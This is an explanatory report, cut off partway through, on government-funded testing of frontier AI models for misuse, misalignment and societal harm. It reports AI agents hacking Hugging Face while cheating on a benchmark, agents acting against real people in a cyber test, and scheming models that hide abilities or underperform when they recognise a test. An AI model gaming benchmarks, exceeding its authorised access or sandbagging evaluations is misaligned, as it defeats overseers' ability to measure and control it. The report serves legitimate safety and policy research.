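# Publicly Funded Evaluations of Misuse, Misalignment and Societal Impact in Frontier AI Models

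## What is tested, and who does the testing

Publicly funded evaluations of frontier AI models are tests and studies that governments pay for to learn what harm the most capable AI systems could do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government, is the best-funded agency that does this regularly, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The United States has a smaller counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In the European Union, the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act.

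Anyone spending public money on these evaluations needs to know which ones a public body could fund, how they differ from capability benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare how well models perform), and how to assess a model's effects on society once millions of people use it. The answers depend heavily on when in a model's life a test takes place and who runs it.

### Frontier models, evaluations and threat models

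A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, sets the cut-off at one year behind the state of the art on a broad suite of capability benchmarks. Under that rule, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a frontier model in late 2026 but will no longer be one once the best models are more than a year ahead of it.

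Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation that operates it. They reserve "verification" for checking a specific claim, such as how much computing power a company used in training. A risk evaluation is an evaluation designed to inform a decision about a specified harm.

On 1 December 2026, AISI published an example that used Zero Energy, a simulation of the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI had spent five months on Zero Energy, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It gave each model a machine connected to the network but no login credentials for it. The model's only objective was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research division. Help Net Security's *AI models crack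 AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, reached the objective in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and where the AI model matters. In Zero Energy, roughly, an outsider without a password wants a company's research and leaves the whole break-in to an AI model. This limits how far the result generalises. The simulated network had automated protection on its machines but no human defenders, and it lacked the cloud services on which most organisations rely. A mistake in the router's configuration also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which is a different threat model and needs a different experiment. However, AISI called its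 findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and better tools or a larger budget could have improved the models' results.

### Three sources of harm

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately uses a model to cause. The Jakarta Post reports that attackers with AI assistance have recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. Misuse testers try to find out what a model can do at its best, how much more a person can achieve with it than with other means, and how hard its safeguards are to bypass. The model's own tendencies matter less, because a perfectly obedient model is as useful to a criminal as to anyone else.

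A model is misaligned when it pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that in July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI (models that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision) hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. A capability test can show that a model is able to break into a company, but not how often it would do so unasked, which is a matter of propensity. Testing is hardest when a model covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend, which Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) calls scheming. A scheming model might hide its abilities from testers, and good behaviour from a model that recognises a test is weak evidence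 of how it behaves elsewhere.

Ordinary use at large scale can also cause harm, even when no user is malicious and the model does what users ask. AISI found in December 2025 that nearly 10 percent of people in the UK used chatbots or similar systems for emotional purposes every week. Some of them could come to depend on the chatbot without any single conversation looking wrong. Brundage and colleagues list addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm among such effects, and observe that outside assessments usually cover harm that appears in a single use and neglect extended use. Evidence about these effects has to come from studying many people over time.

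A single ability, such as persuasion, can fall under all three headings. It is a misuse problem when a propagandist uses a model to sway voters, a misalignment problem when a model manipulates the staff who oversee it, and a societal problem when millions of people gradually come to take their opinions from a few chatbots. AISI's research areas reflect this overlap. "Autonomy" includes whether models can manipulate humans, while "human influence" covers the use of AI to change people's views and reduce their autonomy. Brundage and colleagues divide the risks slightly differently. They group a model's plain mistakes with the pursuit of wrong goals as unintended behaviour, and they add a separate category for the theft of models or user data, which depends largely on a company's computer security.

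### The stages of testing

A developer saves versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Its staff often use the model well before the public can. Testers can evaluate the model during training, during this internal use, shortly before release or afterwards.

During training, a tester can examine what the process rewards. Apollo Research holds that a developer must be able to claim four things with confidence: that training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developers, that strong tests found no propensity for subversion, that the model never attempted it in internal use, and that the model's reasoning would reveal an attempt. An outsider who receives only the finished model can investigate the claim about test behaviour but depends on the developer's word about training and internal use.

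Internal use exposes the model to real work and systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) places some of the most severe risks at this stage, when a misaligned model might start running without authorisation on the company's own computers or tamper with its successor. Much of what a tester can learn at this stage is about the company, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs and how staff respond to worrying behaviour. Apollo Research concludes that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research has an interest in that conclusion, since it has been taking steps to become an evaluator inside the companies, but the timing of the incident supports the conclusion.

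Until recently, most outside testers got access to a model just before its release. At that point the model is close to the one the public will get, and the developer can still change it. Brundage and colleagues cite safety problems that the British and American institutes found at this stage and developers addressed before launch. Testers usually have little time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes arrangements that range from no access before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

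After release, anyone can test a model, and its effects on society at large can be measured for the first time, though harm may already have happened by then. Safeguards on the public version can hide what the underlying model can do, and query limits may leave testers with too few runs for a statistically sound result. Findings also go out of date quickly, because developers keep changing both the model and the software around it. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding stays valid.

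### Kinds of tester and levels of access

Researchers sort access by how much of the model and its surroundings a tester may see.

| Access | What the tester gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to the tester's inputs | Finding dangerous abilities and ways round safeguards, with less certainty about abilities that did not appear |
| Grey-box | Some internal signals too, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word | More precise measurements |
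| White-box | The weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and the activations (the numbers it computes as it works) | Searching for abilities that questioning alone leaves hidden |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, logs and internal documents | Checking a company's claims about its training and safeguards |

Researchers define these labels differently. Misuse tests depend a great deal on whether the tester has a "helpful-only" version of the model, one without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model is capable of the task. Charnock and colleagues count queries to such a version as black-box access, but Brundage and colleagues do not. A statement that evaluators had black-box access therefore doesn't establish whether the safeguards were on. The two papers also classify access to the model's written reasoning,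 its "chain of thought", differently.

The developer has every kind of access to the model, and more staff and computing power than any outsider, but it also wants to release the model. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early, and they think insiders are prone to groupthink.

A hired evaluator brings a fresh view, but usually works under a confidential contract whose terms the developer can influence. In September 2026 leading AI companies promised to go further. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes the commitment as giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work directly. The two firms already ran a joint business group, and Tom's Guide reports that a group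 of evaluators argued against significant commercial ties of that kind in an open letter. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including Apollo Research and the research non-profit METR. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of partners but judges that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

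Independent researchers, such as those at universities, mostly use the same public interface as any customer. They can choose their own questions and publish without a developer's consent, and their work is easier to scale up than work that needs confidential information. However, they have to test with the safeguards on, and a provider may switch to a weaker version of the model at busy times without telling them.

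Public bodies can often get more access than other outside testers. By May 2026 the US centre, then called CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allowed tests in classified settings, which helps when the threat model is secret. Access still had clear limits. In January 2026 the deepest outside testing known to Brundage and colleagues, by public and private bodies together, drew only on queries through an interface, some non-public documents, the model's reasoning, helpful-only versions, companies' private statements on specific points and one staff interview.

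The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update, grey-box access with substantial information for a significant jump in capability, and white-box access with comprehensive information for a step change.

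British testers depend on the goodwill of American companies and the American government. In September 2026, Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before release. Later that month the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their newest models from AISI until US authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had meanwhile paused its own riskiest cyber tests after agents in one of them acted against real people. In October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would again test models before release. Asked by a reporter how durable the arrangement was, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed" about permanence, according to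 NDTV Profit.

### The state institutes since 2023

The UK launched its AI Safety Institute at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, building on a taskforce from earlier that year. The United States founded an institute of the same name within NIST that month, and Japan followed in February 2024. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to form an international network of such institutes. Canada, France and Australia were among the members that set up their own institutes over the next year and a half.

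Several bodies then dropped the word "safety" from their names. In February 2025 the British body became the AI Security Institute, to signal a focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. Some observers took this to mean that the institute would not address algorithmic bias and free speech. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science that December. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST's consortium of companies and universities dropped "safety" in 2026. CAISI took its present name, CAISSI, that autumn.

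Both national bodies also moved closer to the heads of their governments in 2026. AISI went to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet in July. In October the Trump administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports fears that the White House could alter or mute CAISI's findings, and hopes that being closer to the president will bring it prominence and money. Outsiders have little material for judging this, because the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In November CAISI was still not publishing its research.

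## How a risk evaluation differs from a capability benchmark

In July 2026 the American centre's parent agency, NIST, opened a public testing scheme called the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Developers can submit models for testing on data that NIST keeps secret. The first three tasks involve analysing images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. AITE started with results from a single model. NIST wants it to cover hundreds of tasks eventually and plans a public leaderboard that names each model.

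AITE is a capability benchmark. NIST gives every model the same data and scores them all the same way, so developers can compare their model with others. A low score in genomics means geneticists might want a different model. AISI's Zero Energy simulation also produces a score, but a high score there means greater risk for any company with a similar network.

Because both kinds of test produce percentages, it is easy to read one as the other. They differ on at least six points.

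| | Capability benchmark | Risk evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How well does the model perform compared with others? | Could the model cause or enable a specified harm? |
| Threat model | Not needed | Determines the tasks, tools and budget |
| Elicitation (effort to bring out full ability) | The same standard set-up for every model, often modest | As much as the attacker in the threat model could manage |
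| Average or worst case | Average over all tasks | Worst realistic outcome, such as one success in many attempts |
| Secrecy of the tasks | Public, or withheld to keep answers out of training data | Often withheld, also because the tasks can contain dangerous information |
| Decision | Which model to buy, study or improve | Whether to release the model, restrict it or add safeguards |

Most of these differences follow from the threat model. An evaluator who worries about a lone criminal with a month and $1,000 will choose different tasks and budgets from one who worries about a state weapons programme. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, finds that evaluators often leave such assumptions unstated, and proposes that they describe the attacker on six points before they start: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation,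 infrastructure, money and time. Without that description, two laboratories can both report that a model gives no serious help with cyberattacks while having different attackers in mind.

NIST makes no claim of this kind for AITE, and its *FAQs* warn readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks. A second NIST project, the TEVV-Athlon, comes closer to risk evaluation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a draft method for organisations that want to build a test around their own objectives. If an organisation's objective is to prevent a particular harm, its test could be a risk evaluation.

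Secrecy is the least reliable way to tell the two kinds of test apart. NIST withholds AITE's data because a model that has seen the answers in training can score well without having the ability. Risk evaluators have this problem too, and a detailed test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen also partly explains how to make one. Even so, WMDP, a well-known test of knowledge relevant to weapons, is public.

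A risk evaluation should inform a decision whose criteria were set in advance. Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after the 2024 Seoul summit, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared them with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They recommend if-then rules. If a model reaches a certain level on a measure of danger, the company must reach a matching level of protection, with a safety margin, or pause. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often depended on unmeasurable words such as "severe". An evaluator can therefore produce a careful result and have no clear threshold to compare it with.

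*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that general risk-management standards separate analysing a risk from judging whether it is acceptable, and use "risk evaluation" only for the judgement. AI testers tend to use "evaluation" for gathering evidence, and this difference causes some confusion.

### Repeated attempts

An average can badly mislead a risk evaluator, because an attacker may need only one success.

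Suppose that a model breaks into a certain network in 2 percent of its attempts. On a benchmark it scores 2 percent and lands near the bottom of the ranking. An attacker who can try 100 times fails every time with probability 0.98^100, or about 13 percent. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. In this example, the attacker's chances pass 50 percent at the 35th attempt and 95 percent at the 149th. Attempts can also be cheap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, puts the average cost of a long run at about $10, so 100 attempts would cost about $1,000. Irregular, an AI security company that worked with AISI on these tests, divides the total cost by the number of successes, which here gives $500 per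 break-in.

The calculation assumes that each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, regardless of the outcome of the others. Real attempts often fail for a shared reason. If a model succeeds in 20 percent of attempts against one network in ten and never against the other nine, its average is still 2 percent, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts against a randomly chosen network succeeds is only about 10 percent. A benchmark average can hide similar variation between tasks. A model that always solves one task in fifty and never solves the rest also scores 2 percent, and retries don't improve its score. The formula therefore requires the success rate on the attacker's specific task.

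The attacker must also be able to recognise a success. In a cyberattack this is usually easy, because a stolen password either works or doesn't. Someone with 100 different recipes for a poison, two of which are correct, has no easy way to find out which two. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much recognition matters by letting six models submit answers repeatedly and telling them either whether each answer was correct or only that it had arrived. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many disciplines, retries added 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of real software repairs, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. On the other three benchmarks, feedback made no statistically significant difference to eventual success. Even the figures without feedback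 overstate an attacker's chances, because the study gave credit if any submitted answer was correct, whereas a real attacker might have to choose one.

Failed attempts must also have few consequences for the attacker, a condition the formula leaves out. A clumsy break-in can alert the defenders, and an AI company can close the account of a customer who keeps trying.

The same arithmetic causes trouble for testers. McFadyen and colleagues ran each model five times on each task under each set of conditions, which is already expensive. A model with a 2 percent success rate would fail all five runs about 90 percent of the time, and even a model with a 45 percent success rate would fail all five about 5 percent of the time.

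### Elicitation and computing budgets

Elicitation can involve better prompts, software tools, more computing time or further training. Someone who runs a benchmark has good reason to keep elicitation equal for all models so that the comparison is fair, but an attacker will use whatever works.

Testers can easily do too little to bring out a model's abilities. AISI points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show how many more tasks a model could solve with more engineering, and that a bug in the test software can make a capable model fail. When AISI and its foreign counterparts tested AI agents together in 2025, they focused on testing methods, because earlier exercises had shown that small changes in method can greatly alter the results.

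AISI's main findings on this subject in 2026 concern test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while working on a task. Testers measure it in tokens, the fragments of words a model reads and writes, and usually limit the number to keep costs down. AISI and Irregular found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual limit. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's cyber tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

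That summer, AISI's *More compute, more capability* expressed the effect as working time. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80 percent chance of completing cyber tasks that would take a skilled person roughly 2 hours. With a limit of 50 million tokens, they had the same chance of completing 14-hour tasks. Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the measured trend over the previous year was about 60 percent steeper at the higher limit. A government that relied on tests at the lower limit would have underestimated both how capable the models were and how fast they were improving.

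Fixed compute limits understate models' abilities most on long tasks, because the compute a task needs grows roughly in line with the time it would take a person. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, one of its simulated network attacks. No model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues checked whether the effect extends beyond cybersecurity by comparing scores at the budgets that published evaluations typically use with scores at larger budgets.

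| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Work at a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
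| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains are uncertain by about 10 or 11 points either way, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Compute still matters for software, despite the small gains there, because AISI found an improvement of about 25 percent on the same two benchmarks when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Some published evaluations of software work already allow a budget that large, so raising it further added little.

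On HealthBench, by contrast, every model stopped improving within the usual small budget. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit. If that is right, tests with small budgets underestimate ability more in cybersecurity than in fields where the model gets no feedback. It isn't yet clear whether biology and chemistry provide such feedback.

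METR (2026) concludes from this kind of evidence that a plain score is good enough when more spending hardly changes it, but that the measure must account for spending when more spending improves the result. AISI likewise wants evaluators to report a curve of performance against budget. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the score is only a lower bound.

The right budget also depends on the threat model. McFadyen and colleagues note that results at high budgets are informative about well-resourced attackers, and results at low budgets about everyone else.

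Long runs use a lot of compute, so evaluators would like to predict their results from shorter ones. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* describes a full evaluation with 107 tasks, five runs of each and 50 million tokens per run. Its statistical method could distinguish successive generations of models from 20 runs that stopped at 1 million tokens. However, it was hard to predict which new tasks a new model would be able to solve. Short runs may therefore be adequate for ranking models, as a benchmark does, but a risk evaluator most needs to know about the new tasks. The paper also reports that one longer run and several parallel attempts improve results in different ways, so the retry formula can't replace a test with a higher token limit.

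### Low scores and saturation

A success proves that a model can do something, at least under the conditions of the test, but a failure shows only that it didn't do it with those particular prompts, tools, budget and number of attempts. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent of the time with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a danger threshold. A model might also recognise the test and deliberately underperform. Once a company has published a model's weights, other people can keep improving the model for years with tools and training that the original testers never tried.

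Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. This claim is too strong for weak models. If a model fails the easiest steps of an attack across many runs with a generous budget, and more compute doesn't help, it probably can't carry out the attack. Krueger's point is much more convincing for models close to a threshold, which governments and companies most need to decide about.

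High scores create a different problem. A test is saturated when the best models do so well that it can barely measure further improvement. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores aren't exactly comparable, because Epoch corrected the set in between and reduced it from 50 problems to 43. Still, the next model can solve only about one more problem, so the benchmark can no longer rank the best models. That ranking is the main loss, and mathematicians can restore it by writing harder problems.

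Saturation has worse consequences for a risk test than for a capability benchmark. As long as models fail a test of a skill that an attack requires, a developer can argue that the attack is out of reach. Once a model passes, that argument no longer holds. But passing doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, since an attack usually requires other things as well, such as materials and practical experience.

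Biological and chemical risks seem to be at this stage. Zhang reports that OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 on the practical know-how and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons. The best models in the comparison came within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. In February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. It added that ruling out the next threshold might soon become "difficult or impossible". A developer in this position can assume the model is dangerous and add safeguards, or pay for more demanding evidence, such as an uplift trial with human participants.

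### Safety benchmarks and general capability

Some benchmarks have "safety" in their name or purpose but largely measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, were the first to check this systematically. They combined the results of 12 ordinary benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 26 chat models, weighting the benchmarks to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. Then they calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability score.

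MT-Bench, in which an AI model grades conversations, had a 78.7 percent correlation with general capability. For Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the figure was 62.1 percent. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, and the researchers counted anything below 40 percent as low. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the project, reports that around half of the safety benchmarks had a high correlation. A company could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher safety scores as progress in safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

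MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena both measure how much a judge likes a model's answers, so it is not very surprising that their scores correlate strongly with ability. Ren and colleagues also caution that a low correlation with ability doesn't make a benchmark good, because the benchmark could be measuring something irrelevant or nothing much.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, agreed more with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias benchmark when they release a model.

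Tests of AI agents have similar problems. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared three such tests on the same 18 models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, scored as the safest on AgentHarm, which measures how far an agent goes along with harmful tasks. But it was the worst of the 18 at recognising harmless records on R-Judge, which tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' work. A program that answered "unsafe" to every R-Judge record would score 0.69 on the benchmark's main measure and beat five of 21 models. How closely R-Judge performance tracked general capability also depended on the measure used. Its correlation with a standard knowledge test was 0.71 when performance was averaged over safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 when safe records alone were counted.

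Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark and describe their analysis as exploratory. They saw an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm in their first seven models, but it disappeared when they extended the comparison to 18. This is a reason to be cautious about any correlation based on a handful of models.

However, safety scores can reflect more than ability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, finds that capability and safety improve only partly together, and that safety-specific training reduced agents' vulnerability more than greater capability alone would predict. Before funding a safety benchmark, a public body should therefore ask for evidence of what the scores measure, including their correlation with general capability.

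### Multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge

The hardest tests to classify are question sets about dangerous knowledge. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) includes 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, covers practical biology tasks, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol. Both are structured like benchmarks, with fixed questions, one correct option per question and an average score, but developers also cite them as evidence about weapons risk.

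For example, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that a coding model from Meta answered 78.1 percent of WMDP's biology questions and 64.6 percent of its chemistry questions correctly, the lowest scores among four openly available models. The best of them, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 86.4 and 76.5 percent. The comparison supports the argument that releasing the coding model would add little danger, because anyone can already download a model that scores higher.

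That argument is reasonable but limited. In chemistry, the gap to the next model was only 1.3 points, well within the margin of error. And if every developer compares its model with those already available, each release can raise the level that the next one has to stay below. Stelling and colleagues similarly worry that safety frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors could lead companies to weaken their standards together.

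A model can sometimes answer a multiple-choice question correctly without knowing the subject, for example by picking the option that doesn't fit with the others (*BenchMarker*, 2026). A high score can therefore overstate what the model knows.

A low WMDP score may understate a model's dangerous capabilities, because the standard procedure involves very little elicitation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) followed this procedure, in which the test software checks the probability the model assigns to each answer option. The model has no opportunity to reason at length, use tools or try again. The report acknowledges that the chemistry score doesn't show whether the model would give dangerous help in a conversation or could apply its knowledge to a multi-step task.

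These question sets are probably most useful as a cheap first screen. If a model does little better than chance even with good elicitation, it is unlikely to teach anyone much about chemical weapons, and more expensive tests can wait. A high score justifies running them. Two of the models in the Code World Model comparison answered more than 86 percent of WMDP's biology questions correctly, so WMDP can do little to rule out danger from models at least as capable as these.

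## Measuring how much a model helps a person do harm

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (cited in METR, 2026). Question sets can't show whether a beginner could make use of such a model, because a beginner may not know what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong, or have the practical skill to follow a correct one. The METR essay's author was one of the researchers who then tested this in a real laboratory.

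Uplift is how much more a person achieves with a model than with the other means available to them. To measure it, researchers compare people who have the model with people who don't on the same task.

### Difference, ratio and comparison group

If a share p₀ of people complete a task with ordinary means and a share p₁ complete it with the model, the uplift can be stated as a difference, p₁ − p₀, or as a ratio, p₁ ÷ p₀. The two measures can give very different impressions. A rise from 0.1 to 0.4 percent is a ratio of 4 but a difference of only 0.3 percentage points, which means one or two extra successes if 500 people attempt the task. A rise from 40 to 60 percent is a ratio of 1.5 and a difference of 20 points, which means 100 extra successes among the same number of people.

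An agency that wants to estimate harm needs the difference between success rates with and without the model, along with a guess at how many people will try. The ratio of those rates can look alarming even when hardly anyone succeeds either way, and it is undefined if nobody in the comparison group succeeds.

The result depends largely on what counts as "ordinary means." In a hypothetical test, 5 percent of beginners complete a task with the internet alone, 14 percent with last year's model, 15 percent with a new model and 30 percent with an expert's help. The new model triples the success rate compared with the internet, barely raises it compared with last year's model, and achieves half the rate of expert help. The comparison with the internet suits an agency that wants to know how far AI has changed a threat overall. A company about to release the new model may prefer the comparison with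 last year's model, but this can hide gradual change. Ten releases that each raise the success rate by a tenth together multiply it by about 2.6.

Researchers who use "the internet" as a baseline also have to define it. Search engines now show AI-written answers, so researchers have to block those answers to get a comparison group without AI, and that group resembles fewer and fewer real people. Zhang warns that estimates of added risk can mislead because a shared baseline is often difficult to establish.

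In the largest recent study, the result depended on what the model's help was compared with. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had 527 non-experts write plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Most of the researchers worked for Amazon, and the model was unreleased. Specialists compared the model's help with the teaching of an experienced instructor with a PhD. They rated 19 to 69 percent of the help as expert-level, depending on the field, and all four fields exceeded the study's threshold of 10 percent. But when the researchers compared plans written with the model's help to plans by people who had only a search engine, they found a material improvement only in the radiological field.

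### Questions, red teams and trials

Evaluators of chemical and biological risk use three main methods, which get slower and more realistic in turn.

| Method | Cost | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated questions | About $0.4 million to $2.9 million for two leading sets, then little for each new model | Whether the model has relevant knowledge | Whether a person can find that knowledge and act on it |
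| Expert red-teaming | Specialists' time for every model | That a determined user can get dangerous help | How often a beginner would get it, and how they would manage without the model |
| Trials with people | $1.9 million and over a year of work for the largest laboratory trial | The average effect on a defined group of people | Other kinds of attacker, and later models |

The cost figures come from METR's essay. Surprisingly, the trial cost less than LAB-Bench, the set of practical biology questions. A question set has the advantage that anyone can rerun it on the next model, but models now tend to outscore experts on a new set within months.

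In expert red-teaming, chemists or biologists question a model at length, press it on the difficult steps and judge whether its answers are accurate and complete. Gupta and colleagues consider this useful for finding failures and for proving that a dangerous ability exists, but not for estimating how much a model helps non-experts in general. A red team may overstate the danger because specialists ask better questions than beginners and spot the model's mistakes. It may also understate the danger if specialists dismiss advice as obvious when a beginner wouldn't know it.

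A comparison group can make red-teaming more informative. The research organisation RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. It found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. The models dated from summer 2023, and a study of 15 teams could have detected only a very large effect.

Gupta and colleagues used a similar approach with many more people. Some participants wrote a plan without the model on one day and revised it with the model on another. Others worked only with the model or only without it. This design separates the model's effect on writing a plan from its effect on revising one. In at least one field, both effects were statistically significant but went in opposite directions. At least two technical and two operational experts graded each plan without knowing whether a model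 had helped.

The researchers counted uplift as material only if, on at least one measure, the improvement was statistically significant, amounted to at least 10 percent of the scale, and appeared both in new plans and in revised ones. After the radiological result, Amazon added safety training and filters, and the model stayed below the thresholds on a retest.

A strict rule prevents false alarms but misses some real effects. In the chemical field, for example, revising plans with the model improved their operational side, but this did not meet the rule, which also required an improvement in new plans. Most groups had about 45 people, too few to detect a modest effect reliably. Because nobody carried out the plans, the grades are experts' predictions of what would have worked.

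Researchers can check the answers to tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to language models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with models also beat experts who worked without AI, though the experts had no more than 30 minutes per question.

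Only 57 people took part, and ten of them did all the tasks that needed no programming. The models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them. This suggests the novices' skill at using the models limited the results more than the models' knowledge did.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Making something dangerous also takes practical work, and the evidence on that is much less alarming. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject.

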